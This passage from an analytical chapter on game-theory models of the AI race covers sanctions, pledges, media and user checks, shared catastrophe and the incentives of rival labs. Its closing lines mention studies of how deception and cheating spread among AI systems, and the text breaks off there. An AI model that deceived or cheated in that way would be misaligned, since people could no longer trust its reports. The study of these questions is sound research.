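The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, since nobody could retaliate afterwards. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Tit-for-tat also requires each player to see the other's moves accurately, without giving up any payoff to do so. If one of two tit-for-tat players misreads a single move, they take turns defecting, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5.

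In one version of the short AI race, the number of rounds is random and averages 100, so the chance of another round is 0.99. Although this is far above 0.5, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* confirms that conditionally safe developers, who play a form of tit-for-tat, still do no better than always-safe ones.

Retaliation can't undo the careless developer's early lead, which wins it the whole prize. It only reduces that developer's market income, from 2.4 to 2 per round with the game's usual values. The loss adds up to about 26 over the whole race, compared with a prize of 10,000. In very long races, where market income matters more than the prize, conditionally safe developers have an advantage.

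### Clusters and hubs

In a network, players meet only those they are linked to, so cooperators can form clusters. Suppose each player on a grid plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours, then copies the strategy of whoever earned the most among them and itself. If a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors along a straight line, a cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 9. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and earns 8, so it switches to cooperation and the cooperating block grows. But a lone defector inside that block earns 20 from its four cooperating neighbours, who all copy it.

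According to a widely quoted rule, natural selection favours cooperation on a network if b/c > k, where a cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and k is the average number of neighbours. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule in 2006 for a process in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with slightly better chances for those with higher payoffs. The rule assumes weak selection and a large network, and it does not describe players who copy their best neighbour. If a parent is instead chosen by payoff and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection doesn't favour cooperation at any value of b/c.

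Many interactions involve more than two players at once. Guo, Meng and Li (2025), in *Evolutionary game dynamics for higher-order interactions*, found that the threshold for cooperation is lower in such groups than in pairs. Larger populations also helped cooperators in group interactions but hurt them in pairwise ones.

*Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* puts the AI race game on several kinds of network. On grids with four or eight neighbours, developers behave almost exactly as they do when everyone races everyone else. Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, make much more difference. In short races, they reduce unsafe development over a wide range of setback probabilities and shrink the dilemma zone without eliminating it. The reduction is larger when a developer's neighbours tend to be linked to each other.

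The payoffs from the short race at p_r = 0.6 show why hubs can favour safety. A careless developer in 50 races at once earns 61 per race while its rivals are careful. Its success leads the rivals to copy it, and its earnings fall to 30.8 per race. A careful hub benefits from being copied, and earns 51 per race once its rivals are careful too.

This result depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across races. When the paper divides that total by the developer's number of links, the results are almost the same as for a population without a network. Summing payoffs makes sense if developers imitate the company with the largest total profit, but not if they compare returns on each project. The result also depends on some developers having many more rivals than others, whereas five companies that all compete with each other form a network without hubs or separate clusters.

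The paper also models developers who commit to safety permanently. In short races at p_r = 0.5, committing the hubs greatly reduces unsafe development among everyone else, and committing less connected developers as well has a smaller effect. In a long race, one committed developer in the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, is usually enough to make everyone safe, even at low setback probabilities, where developers would earn more by taking risks.

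Committed developers do not need to detect carelessness in others, but they must accept any losses from their own caution. Their influence also depends on how others learn. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models with small numbers of unconditional cooperators and notes that the benefits vary with selection intensity.

### Assortment and Hamilton's rule

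Clusters help cooperators because they bring them together more often than chance would. Biologists call this assortment. Suppose that a player meets someone with its own strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator again pays c to give its partner b. If x is the share of cooperators, the two payoffs are:

f_C = rb + (1 − r)xb − c

f_D = (1 − r)xb

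Subtracting the second from the first leaves rb − c, so cooperation spreads if:

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton introduced in the 1960s to explain altruism between relatives. In that case r measures relatedness, but the calculation is the same whatever brings cooperators together. If the benefit is three times the cost, r must exceed 1/3.

Companies can create assortment by refusing to deal with careless partners. To do so, they need alternative partners and reliable information about each other's conduct. Cooperators usually bear the cost of searching and of any business they lose by refusing a partner.

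The same assumption gives a demanding condition in the short AI race. If nearly everyone is careless, careful developers become more common only if r is greater than k, the speed advantage after allowing for setbacks. With s = 1.5, r must exceed 0.6 if the setback probability is 0.6, or 0.15 if it is 0.9. A government could create such sorting by opening a market only to certified developers, so a careless company could not win the prize there. But if there is one worldwide prize, refusing to work with a careless company does not stop it from winning.

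Assortment also fails when the benefits of restraint are global. Suppose a company's precautions lower the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone equally. Careless companies then benefit from those precautions as much as careful ones do, whoever their partners are. The benefit cancels out of the payoff difference and leaves only −c, just as harm that falls equally on all competitors doesn't affect selection between them. Pairing careful companies with each other doesn't change this difference, so cooperation needs something that changes the payoffs themselves.

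### Sanctions and rewards

Safe strategies might survive if developers penalize unsafe rivals or reward safe ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* adds two strategies to the short race, both of which always play SAFE. A "punisher" slows down a rival that played UNSAFE in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge. A "rewarder" speeds up a rival that played SAFE, perhaps by lending it staff. Both actions also slow the developer that takes them.

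Suppose punishment reduces both developers' speeds by the same amount, a. If a is at least as large as s, neither makes any progress and nobody wins the prize. Punishers then have the advantage over careless developers throughout the dilemma zone. For smaller values of a in a race with many steps, the paper's payoffs give the condition:

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2a)

| Speed that both lose (a) | Punishers favoured when s = 1.5 |
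|---|---|
| 0 | p_r above 0.78 |
| 0.5 | p_r above 0.71 |
| 1 | p_r above 0.60 |
| 1.5 | p_r above 0.33 |

Punishment can therefore help even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target, but this depends on measuring payoffs per round. As long as a is below s, the careless developer still finishes first and takes the whole prize, but later. If developers compared their total winnings, a sanction that slowed both equally would have no effect unless it stopped the race completely.

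Punishment that slows the punisher too little can deter profitable risk-taking. Suppose s = 1.5, and punishment slows the careless developer by 1 but the punisher by only 0.3. Their speeds are then 0.5 and 0.7, so the punisher wins the race. This makes punishers risk-dominant at every setback probability, including zero, where all developers would earn 50 per cent more if everyone were careless. The paper calls this loss of profitable risk-taking over-regulation, a judgement that again counts only developers' earnings.

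For rewards, let d be the speed that a developer gains from a reward and a the speed that its rival gives up to provide it. Rewarders have the advantage over careless developers if:

p_r > 1 − (1 + d − a)/(3s)

Rewards therefore help only if they add more speed than they take away. With d = 3, a = 1.5 and s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But careful developers who accept rewards without giving any do better than the rewarders and replace them. Careless developers can then spread again until new rewarders appear. Rewarders remain rare, but they make it easier for other careful developers to return.

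In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do. Rewards work better only when giving one slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more. When both strategies are available, punishers tend to replace rewarders because punishers accept rewards without giving any back. The advantage of rewards is that they don't suppress risk-taking when setbacks are unlikely. The paper therefore recommends rewards when the level of risk is unknown, and strong sanctions when people can establish early that it is high.

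Rivals in this model always know whether the other developer played UNSAFE in the previous round, and only careful developers can punish. Real companies could use the same methods against a careful rival. The paper mentions cyberattacks as an example but does not model them. Developers who enforce safety also bear the burden themselves, while other careful developers benefit without contributing.

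### Voluntary commitments

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing carelessness only in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know how likely setbacks are. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a pledge system that doesn't require this knowledge. Before a race, two developers can pledge to play SAFE, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. A developer that breaks the pledge faces a sanction, but one that never made it can be careless without penalty.

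Pledgers in the model play SAFE against each other but UNSAFE against anyone who refuses to pledge. To see why this matters, leave out cheating, market income and the cost of making a pledge. In units of B/W, two pledgers earn 1/2 each. In every other pairing of pledgers and openly careless developers, both play UNSAFE and earn k/2. If x is the share of pledgers, their payoff advantage is:

x/2 + (1 − x)k/2 − k/2 = x(1 − k)/2

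This is positive whenever k is below 1, which is exactly when developers earn more if everyone is safe. Pledgers then spread from any starting share. If k is above 1, openly careless developers spread instead. The pledge removes the dilemma zone without anyone needing to know p_r, because it lets careful developers find each other and stops careless ones from winning easily.

Cheaters, who pledge and then play UNSAFE, complicate this. Suppose a cheater moves at speed s = 1.5, the other developer moves at 1, and a sanction slows the cheater by 1, to 0.5. If imposing the sanction slows the punisher by only 0.3, to 0.7, the punisher wins. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and the cheater still wins, although slowly. Punishment therefore makes cheating a losing strategy when it slows the cheater a lot and the punisher only a little, but cheating can survive when punishment slows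 the punisher too much.

Simulations by Han and colleagues, with 100 developers and five strategies, follow this pattern. Openly careless developers are most common when setbacks are unlikely, and pledgers who punish cheaters are most common in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher setback probabilities, developers who are always safe without making a pledge become the most common. Some cheaters survive when punishment is inefficient. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes cheaters, but the model leaves out what this would cost the institution.

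The paper contrasts its proposal with the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would agree in advance to share extremely large profits with society. In the short race game, the clause would change little unless it covered nearly the whole prize, because the thresholds don't depend on the prize's size as long as the prize far outweighs market income. With the usual values, giving away 90 per cent of the prize would still leave 10 per round, compared with a market income of 4 for both developers together.

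Pledges might be harder to sustain in larger races. If five developers had to agree unanimously, one refusal would release the other four from the pledge. A smaller group could pledge anyway, but its members would be playing SAFE against a careless rival, which the two-player pledge avoids. Voluntary pledges also have a weakness when carelessness harms outsiders, because developers have no reason to make a pledge that would protect others at their own expense.

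### Several populations at once

Developers also depend on users, regulators and journalists, who have interests of their own. Modellers can represent each group as a separate population whose members copy only one another. If x_ij is the share of population i that uses strategy j, the multi-population replicator equation is:

dx_ij/dt = x_ij (f_ij − f̄_i)

Here f_ij is the strategy's payoff and f̄_i is the average payoff in the same population. A careful developer therefore competes for imitators with other developers, but its payoff may depend on how many users check products. When a population has only two strategies, its equation takes the familiar form:

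dx_i/dt = x_i(1 − x_i) × (payoff difference between the two strategies)

These equations can produce cycles because the difference in payoff between a population's strategies need not depend on how common those strategies are in that population. In Hawk-Dove, each additional Hawk lowers the payoff to being a Hawk, which pushes the population back to its rest point. But if developers meet only users, an additional careless developer does not lower the payoff to carelessness. That payoff falls only when users become more careful, and by then the share of careless developers may have overshot its rest point. When every population has two strategies and members never meet their own population, a mixed rest point cannot attract the populations from all nearby states. They may circle it, or move away until one strategy takes over.

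In the models below, unsafe products harm the users who adopt them, and developers don't race each other for a prize. The models therefore fit ordinary product safety better than a race between leading AI companies.

#### Users who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers who interact for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the product and some never do. Others check it and stop using it after an unsafe round. Still others check every round at first, but only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row. Han reports that similar trust-based strategies can outcompete tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when players lose some payoff each time they check.

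In one example, a developer earns 4 per round when a user adopts its product. Safety costs 0.5 per round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. Against users who always adopt, a developer averages 3.5 if it is safe and 3.9 if it is unsafe. Against users who check, an unsafe developer loses their business after one round and averages only 0.39. If all users start by adopting the product, safety has the higher payoff when more than about 11 per cent of them check.

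Checking has a cost, so once developers are safe, users who always adopt do better than users who check. When too few users check, unsafe developers spread, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The simulated populations cycle this way when the cost of checking is 0.5. At a cost of 1, developers become unsafe and users eventually stop adopting their products. When the cost is very low, developers quickly become safe.

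Bashir and colleagues identify three simple stable outcomes:

- Products are unsafe and nobody uses them. This is stable if unsafe products harm users on balance.
- Products are unsafe but everyone uses them. This is stable if users still benefit on balance and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Products are safe and everyone uses them. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

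Users who check can deter unsafe developers for a time, but universal trust in safe products lasts only if the penalty is large enough. The model applies this penalty every time a user adopts an unsafe product, whether or not that user checks. It therefore assumes that officials detect every such case, and it leaves out the cost of detection.

Safe development persisted at higher checking costs when Bashir and colleagues used agents that learned by trial and error instead of copying others. The agents occasionally tried strategies at random, which kept some users checking. At a checking cost of 2, 56 per cent of developers were still safe when agents had a 10 per cent chance of experimenting, but nearly all were unsafe when the chance was 1 per cent.

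#### Users who rely on the media

Users can also pay others to investigate developers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) models a media outlet that correctly identifies safe and unsafe developers with probability q and charges its users for the cost of investigating. A free outlet gives random recommendations. Other users ignore the media and adopt either every product or none.

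Let g be the share of users who follow the accurate outlet, b the developer's benefit from adoption and c the cost of safety. A safe developer wins these users with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. All other users treat the two alike. The payoff difference between safe and unsafe development is therefore:

f_safe − f_unsafe = (2q − 1)bg − c

With b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, safe development has the higher payoff if more than 31 per cent of users follow an outlet that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the outlet is right 70 per cent of the time, the threshold is 63 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy, safe development has the lower payoff even if every user follows the outlet.

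Here too, once most products are safe, users save money by ignoring the media and adopting everything. Unsafe developers then spread among these trusting users, and accurate reporting becomes valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tested more than 1.17 million starting mixes of strategies. In 38.6 per cent, the populations ended with only unsafe products that nobody used. The rest typically cycled instead. The percentage may differ under the standard replicator equation, because the paper's equations also multiply each strategy's growth by one minus its share.

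The collapse was also less permanent in simulations with 100 users and 50 developers, where occasional random changes of strategy let the populations escape from a state in which all products were unsafe and unused. The model assumes that accurate media are available to anyone who pays, so it doesn't explain why an outlet would investigate.

#### Media and regulators with their own incentives

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, make the media a population of their own, alongside users, developers and regulators. Commentators pay for investigations themselves and gain or lose reputation depending on whether their recommendations are correct. Suppose y is the share of users who follow recommendations, and that a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong with probability p_w. Investigating pays if:

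y × p_w × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong) > cost of investigating

If both reputational effects are worth 1 and an uninformed commentator is wrong half the time, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only when more than half of users are listening, and one that costs more than 1 is never worthwhile. So commentators lose their reason to investigate if users stop listening, either because products seem safe or because users have given up on the products.

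In Balabanova and colleagues' model, if all commentators investigate developers, users learn to trust the commentators' recommendations and developers become safe without effective regulation. Regulators have little reason to act because unsafe developers already lose their customers. In another version, commentators investigate regulators instead, and users adopt products only where regulation is effective. All four groups keep cooperating in this version only if investigating benefits commentators, the fine exceeds the developer's cost of safety, and regulators gain more from adoption, for example through taxes, than effective regulation costs them.

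Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, apply a similar approach to AI companies that can produce true or false information. Let y be the share of users who adopt the information and z the share of regulators who enforce the rules. A company earns more from true information if:

y × (market return + reputation loss avoided) + z × (reward + fine avoided) > cost of producing true information

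Users and regulators can therefore partly replace each other. Companies need stronger official incentives if few users adopt the information, and more market pressure if enforcement is weak. Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can contain misinformation.

A reward has the same effect on a company as a fine of equal size, but the government pays the reward and collects the fine. The model includes the general cost of regulation in the regulator's payoff but leaves out the rewards and fines themselves. A government that had to fund large rewards might decide not to regulate at all.

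## Harm that falls on every competitor

Sanctions, pledges and attentive users all work by lowering what careless developers earn compared with careful ones. A disaster that costs every developer the same amount makes no such difference. If every strategy's payoff falls by h, the population's average payoff also falls by h, and the replicator equation becomes:

ds_i/dt = s_i [(f_i − h) − (f̄ − h)] = s_i (f_i − f̄)

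The loss cancels out, however large it is. It cancels even if it grows as careless strategies spread.

Suppose that defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 create a danger that lowers every player's payoff by 10(1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators. A cooperator now earns 3x − 10(1 − x) and a defector earns 1 + 4x − 10(1 − x). The defector still earns 1 + x more, so the share of cooperators follows the same path as it would without the danger, but the average payoff falls towards −9 instead of 1.

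| Time | Cooperators | Average payoff without the shared loss | Average payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 2.25 | −2.75 |
| 6.55 | 1% | 1.03 | −8.87 |

A catastrophe that lowers every competitor's payoff by the same amount therefore does not select against those who cause it. When careless companies bore the losses from their own accidents, an average loss of 2.5 was enough to make precautions spread, but a shared loss of 1,000 would have no effect. The same holds under the Fermi rule, which depends only on payoff differences. If a disaster instead takes the same fraction of everyone's payoff, the differences shrink, so defection still spreads but more slowly.

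Real harms are rarely shared this evenly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem, in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

### When the harm stays within a group

Shared harm can affect selection if it strikes some groups and spares others. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, modelled this with climate agreements in mind. Players start with an endowment b and meet in random groups of N. Cooperators contribute a fraction c of their endowment. If a group has fewer than M cooperators, then with probability r all its members lose whatever they have left.

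A player's own contribution prevents the loss only if exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute. Let q be the probability of that. Contributing always costs cb, and with probability q it removes a risk r of losing b, so:

f_C − f_D = b(rq − c)

In groups of six that need three contributors, q = 10x²(1 − x)³. This is close to zero when contributors are rare, because the group will fail anyway, and when they are very common, because it will succeed anyway. Contributing therefore pays only in between. With c = 0.1, the replicator equation gives these results:

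| Risk r | Cooperators needed at the start | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Cooperation always declines | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 70% |
| 1 | 12% | 74% |

In a finite population, chance can raise the number of cooperators above the starting threshold. Santos and Pacheco found that when the risk was high, a population of 50 spent most of its time with cooperators in the majority, whatever its starting mix.

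Small groups sustained cooperation more easily than large ones because one person's contribution is much more likely to be decisive in a small group. By the formula above, if half the members must contribute and c is still 0.1, cooperation can survive in groups of four when r is above 0.23, but in groups of 48 only when r is above 0.86. Santos and Pacheco concluded that several local agreements may work better than a world summit.

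In the model with many groups, cooperators gain because they are in successful groups slightly more often than defectors, thanks to their own contributions. This advantage disappears when the whole population is one group. Cooperators and defectors then succeed or fail together, so the loss again cancels out and defectors stay ahead by cb. A handful of AI developers facing one worldwide catastrophe are also a single group, with no other groups to outperform.

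Gradual risks can work against cooperation in a different way. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026), a group with d defectors fails with probability 1 − ρ^d, where ρ is between 0 and 1, and every member loses L if it does. With ρ = 0.8 and L = 10, the first defector adds 2 to each member's expected loss, but the fifth adds only 0.8. The incentive to cooperate is therefore weakest where defection is already common, unless enough cooperators join to activate a scheme that protects the whole group.

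In the AI race game, shared harm affects only a pair of rivals. In the supplement to *To regulate or not*, a careless developer's setback can also destroy some or all of its careful rival's earnings. This doesn't change the thresholds for short races. In long races it helps careless developers, because their own losses stay the same while their careful rivals lose more. With the usual parameter values and no monitoring, always-safe developers have the advantage when the probability of a setback is above 0.64 if it harms only the careless developer, or above 0.74 if the rival loses everything too. For conditionally safe developers, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

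*To regulate or not* presents this as beneficial because, in long races with p_r below 0.5, developers earn more if all are careless than if all are safe. But the calculation does not adjust the payoff of two careless developers for the risk that one's setback ruins the other. If their setbacks were independent and each one ruined both, developers would earn more from universal safety once p_r passed 0.29, and much of the apparent benefit from sharing the risk would disappear.

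### When harm changes the payoffs

Damage can also influence selection by changing which strategy pays more. In a fishery, for example, the advantage of fishing intensively over fishing lightly depends on how many fish are left, and the number left depends on how people have been fishing. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, added an equation for the environment to the replicator equation. Its state n runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). In a rich environment, players face the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a depleted one, the payoffs to cooperators and defectors trade places, so cooperation is better whatever others do. In between, payoffs are a weighted average of the two:

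ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

θ measures how fast cooperators restore the environment relative to how fast defectors degrade it, and a small ε means strategies change faster than the environment. Defectors spread when n is above 1/2, and cooperators spread when it is below. With θ = 2, the environment improves whenever more than a third of players cooperate.

The result is a cycle in which defectors take over while the environment is rich and then deplete it. Once it is poor enough, cooperators spread and restore it, which makes defection attractive again. With these payoffs, the cycles stay the same size.

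More generally, the payoffs in the two environments need not mirror each other. Writing 1 for the rich environment and 0 for the depleted one, Weitz and colleagues show that the cycles grow if:

(P₁ − S₁)/(T₁ − R₁) > (S₀ − P₀)/(R₀ − T₀)

With each cycle, the population then swings closer to the extremes and stays near them longer. If the inequality is reversed, the population and the environment settle at an intermediate state. S₀ − P₀ is what a player gains by cooperating among defectors in a depleted environment, and increasing it can stop the cycles. In one of the paper's examples, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.17, and raising S₀ from 1 to anything above 1.5 would reverse the inequality. Rewarding the first players to cooperate after the environment is depleted can therefore matter more than rewarding those who join a cooperative majority.

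In this model, a depleted environment can still make everyone poorer without favouring either strategy. Cooperators recover only because depletion also reverses the difference between their payoffs and those of defectors. Something similar could happen in AI if a series of accidents made customers willing to pay much more for careful developers' products. The accidents would have to be small enough for the industry to survive and learn from them.

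Feedback does not guarantee recovery either. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), the cost of cooperating and the risk of collective failure change with the level of cooperation. Cooperation can be stable even when risk is low, provided its cost is very low, but the population can always end up in a state where everyone free-rides and both risk and cost are at their maximum.

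### Selection to extinction

The replicator equation cannot show a population dying out because it tracks only each strategy's share of the population, and the shares always add up to 1. Gokhale and Hauert (2016) note that evolutionary models usually assume a constant population size. But the replicator equation is derived from a model in which the total population grows at the average rate, and that growth can be added back.

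Suppose the number of players in the example with the shared loss grows at a rate equal to the average payoff. If 99 per cent cooperate at the start, the defectors' share rises throughout, but the population still grows 45-fold over the first 1.9 units of time. At that point 73 per cent still cooperate, but the average payoff turns negative and the population starts to shrink. It is back to its original size after 3.2 units. By the time 99 per cent are defectors, the population is about three trillionths of its original size, so any real population would be extinct.

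Biologists call this evolutionary suicide: a population adapts in a way that destroys its own ability to persist. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* has a clear case. Soil microbes release enzymes that turn organic matter into food for all the microbes nearby. A microbe that devotes a fraction φ of its resources to enzymes has 1 − φ left for its own growth, so its growth rate is:

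(1 − φ)G − m

G depends on the available food, which is the same for every microbe, and m is the death rate. A mutant that makes fewer enzymes always grows faster, and its advantage relative to the remaining growth does not weaken as food runs short. In a large, well-mixed population, selection keeps lowering φ until the food supply can no longer support the microbes. In small populations, chance can sometimes prevent this by eliminating such a mutant before it spreads.

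In *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism*, cells that use nutrients inefficiently and release lactic acid outcompete other cells. The total population grows at first, but under one set of assumptions it collapses once the acid-releasing cells make up about 10 per cent of it, because the acid kills cells faster than they can multiply.

It is unclear how often this happens in nature. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models but that few researchers have studied it empirically. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals among the possible examples, because it may help individuals while making their species more likely to go extinct. The models show that nothing in selection prevents such an outcome, but they don't show that it is common.

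### What foresight changes

Unlike microbes, companies can consider what will happen if they change course. Suppose four companies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same shared loss of 10 times the fraction of companies that are careless. If one company turns careless, it adds 2.5 to every company's loss, including its own.

If all four start out careful, each earns 3. A company that turns careless then earns 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, while each of its rivals drops to −0.5. Selection favours the careless company because it now earns more than its rivals. If the others copy it, all four end up with −9. But a company that compares its own payoff before and after the change would see a fall from 3 to 2.5 and stay careful. It would stay careful whatever its rivals did, because carelessness adds at most 2 to its payoff and the resulting harm always subtracts 2.5.

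This kind of foresight discourages carelessness only when each company causes a large part of the danger it faces. With 20 companies, becoming careless adds only 0.5 to a company's own loss, so it again does better by being careless.

Selection and imitation also respond only to past results, so competitors cannot learn from a disaster that ends the competition. A company that looks ahead can respond to the risk of a disaster that has never occurred, and it can slow down because it expects its rivals to do the same.

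### Racing and pacing with a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh model that kind of restraint. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed g whatever the firms do. As long as the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

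A firm with capability A_i whose rival has capability A_j earns profits at the rate e^(αA_i − βA_j). Its own progress therefore raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, so when both firms progress at full speed, its profits grow at rate α − β.

Suppose both firms start at the safety threshold. If they pace, they advance together at speed g and face no risk. If they race, their profits grow faster, but they face a hazard, which is here a constant λ. With a discount rate of r, each firm's expected value per unit of current profit is:

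pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1/[r + λ − (α − β)]

Joint pacing is worth more than joint racing if λ > (1 − g)(α − β), that is, if the hazard exceeds the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down. If pacing halves the firms' speed and joint progress raises profits at a rate of 0.1 a year, pacing is better once the hazard passes 0.05 a year, or roughly one chance in 20 of disaster each year. The harm affects this comparison even though it falls on both firms equally, because each firm compares its own payoff in two futures.

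That pacing would be better for both does not mean that they will pace. A firm must also have no reason to depart from it, and each firm's best response depends on what the other is expected to do. Let α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, so that joint progress still raises profits at 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh's results then give three regions for equilibria in which firms respond to the current capabilities and the safety threshold:

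| Hazard per year | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing; no equilibrium has the firms pace permanently |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the same as in the comparison of joint payoffs. Below it, a firm that expects its rival to pace can do better by racing forever. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. It is higher because a leader that slows down alone gives up growth at the full rate α without benefiting from slower progress by its rival. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace, but they may race because each expects the other to.

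Only the leader's capability determines the risk, so a follower cannot reduce the danger by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races while the leader slows or pauses until the follower catches up, as long as the leader is not too far past the safety threshold. Both then advance together. In one example in the middle region, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows for a rival committed to racing, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. Slowing down is the better choice if the leader expects the rival to start pacing after catching up.

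Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose that rivals can see a model, and that it affects profits and risk, only when its developer deploys it, some time L after building it. A firm can then race in secret for that long before its rival responds. In the middle region, pacing can last only if L is below some limit. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 0.2, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

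| Hazard per year | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.7 years |
| 0.08 | 2.2 years |
| 0.10 | 4.1 years |

Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag. But in this version of the model, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag and hazard. The two firms start level, so a firm that slows down alone gives up profit without lowering the risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track firms' internal progress could shorten the lag.

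If the two firms instead copied whichever of them earned more, racing would win however dangerous it was, because the more capable firm always earns more and both face the same disaster. The model therefore supports restraint only among firms that look ahead. It also assumes that safety keeps improving during a pause without either firm paying for it.

### When looking ahead is not enough

Foreseeing a disaster is of little use to a company that expects its rivals to cause it anyway. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In their model, dividing the same total resources among more companies increases both total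 speed and the risk that AGI ends in disaster when it arrives.

When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose each company would lose 100 in a disaster and the prize is worth 30. If four companies race, the probability of disaster is 18 per cent, and a fifth would raise it to 20 per cent. If the fifth company stays out, it expects to lose 18. If it joins, it expects to lose 20 from a disaster, but it also has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no disaster. That chance is worth 4.8, which reduces its expected loss to 15.2. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

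Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below this critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because companies spend some of the resources on safety, but above it, extra resources increase the risk of disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a company can sometimes make everyone better off by committing itself to a slower, safer approach, but only if its rivals believe the commitment. They then have less reason to hurry.

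In *The Suicide Region*, Tan finds that the size of a shared catastrophe can be irrelevant even to the choices of rivals who look ahead. Each developer decides when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes the prize. If a rival is about to deploy anyway, a developer that waits loses the prize and is no safer from the catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. This argument depends on the rival's deployment being just as dangerous and no easier to prevent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down lowers the risk immediately and can expect its rival to slow down too.

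In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each of these forces contributes. In the model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. If the labs race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 per cent.

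These outcomes differ because each lab bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds, and because each can improve its chance of the prize by arriving earlier. Gan removes these two factors in both possible orders and averages the results. On average, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk, or 44 per cent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of real danger. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose that speed, so fast racing is partly an assumption of the model rather than a result.

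Labs in Gan's model pick one research share and keep it, so they can't use the threats and responses that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a single lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. Labs would slow to the coordinated pace without such a rule if each published its capabilities findings immediately, because none could then get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added. In practice, labs publish after a delay and keep some research private, so their releases would remove only part of the incentive to race.

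## How people and language models play

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model look ahead, while developers in the evolutionary models copy whoever earns more. Experiments can help show which description is closer to real behaviour. Researchers have run the AI race game with people and with language models, and tested how deception and cheating spread among AI systems.

### A race between people

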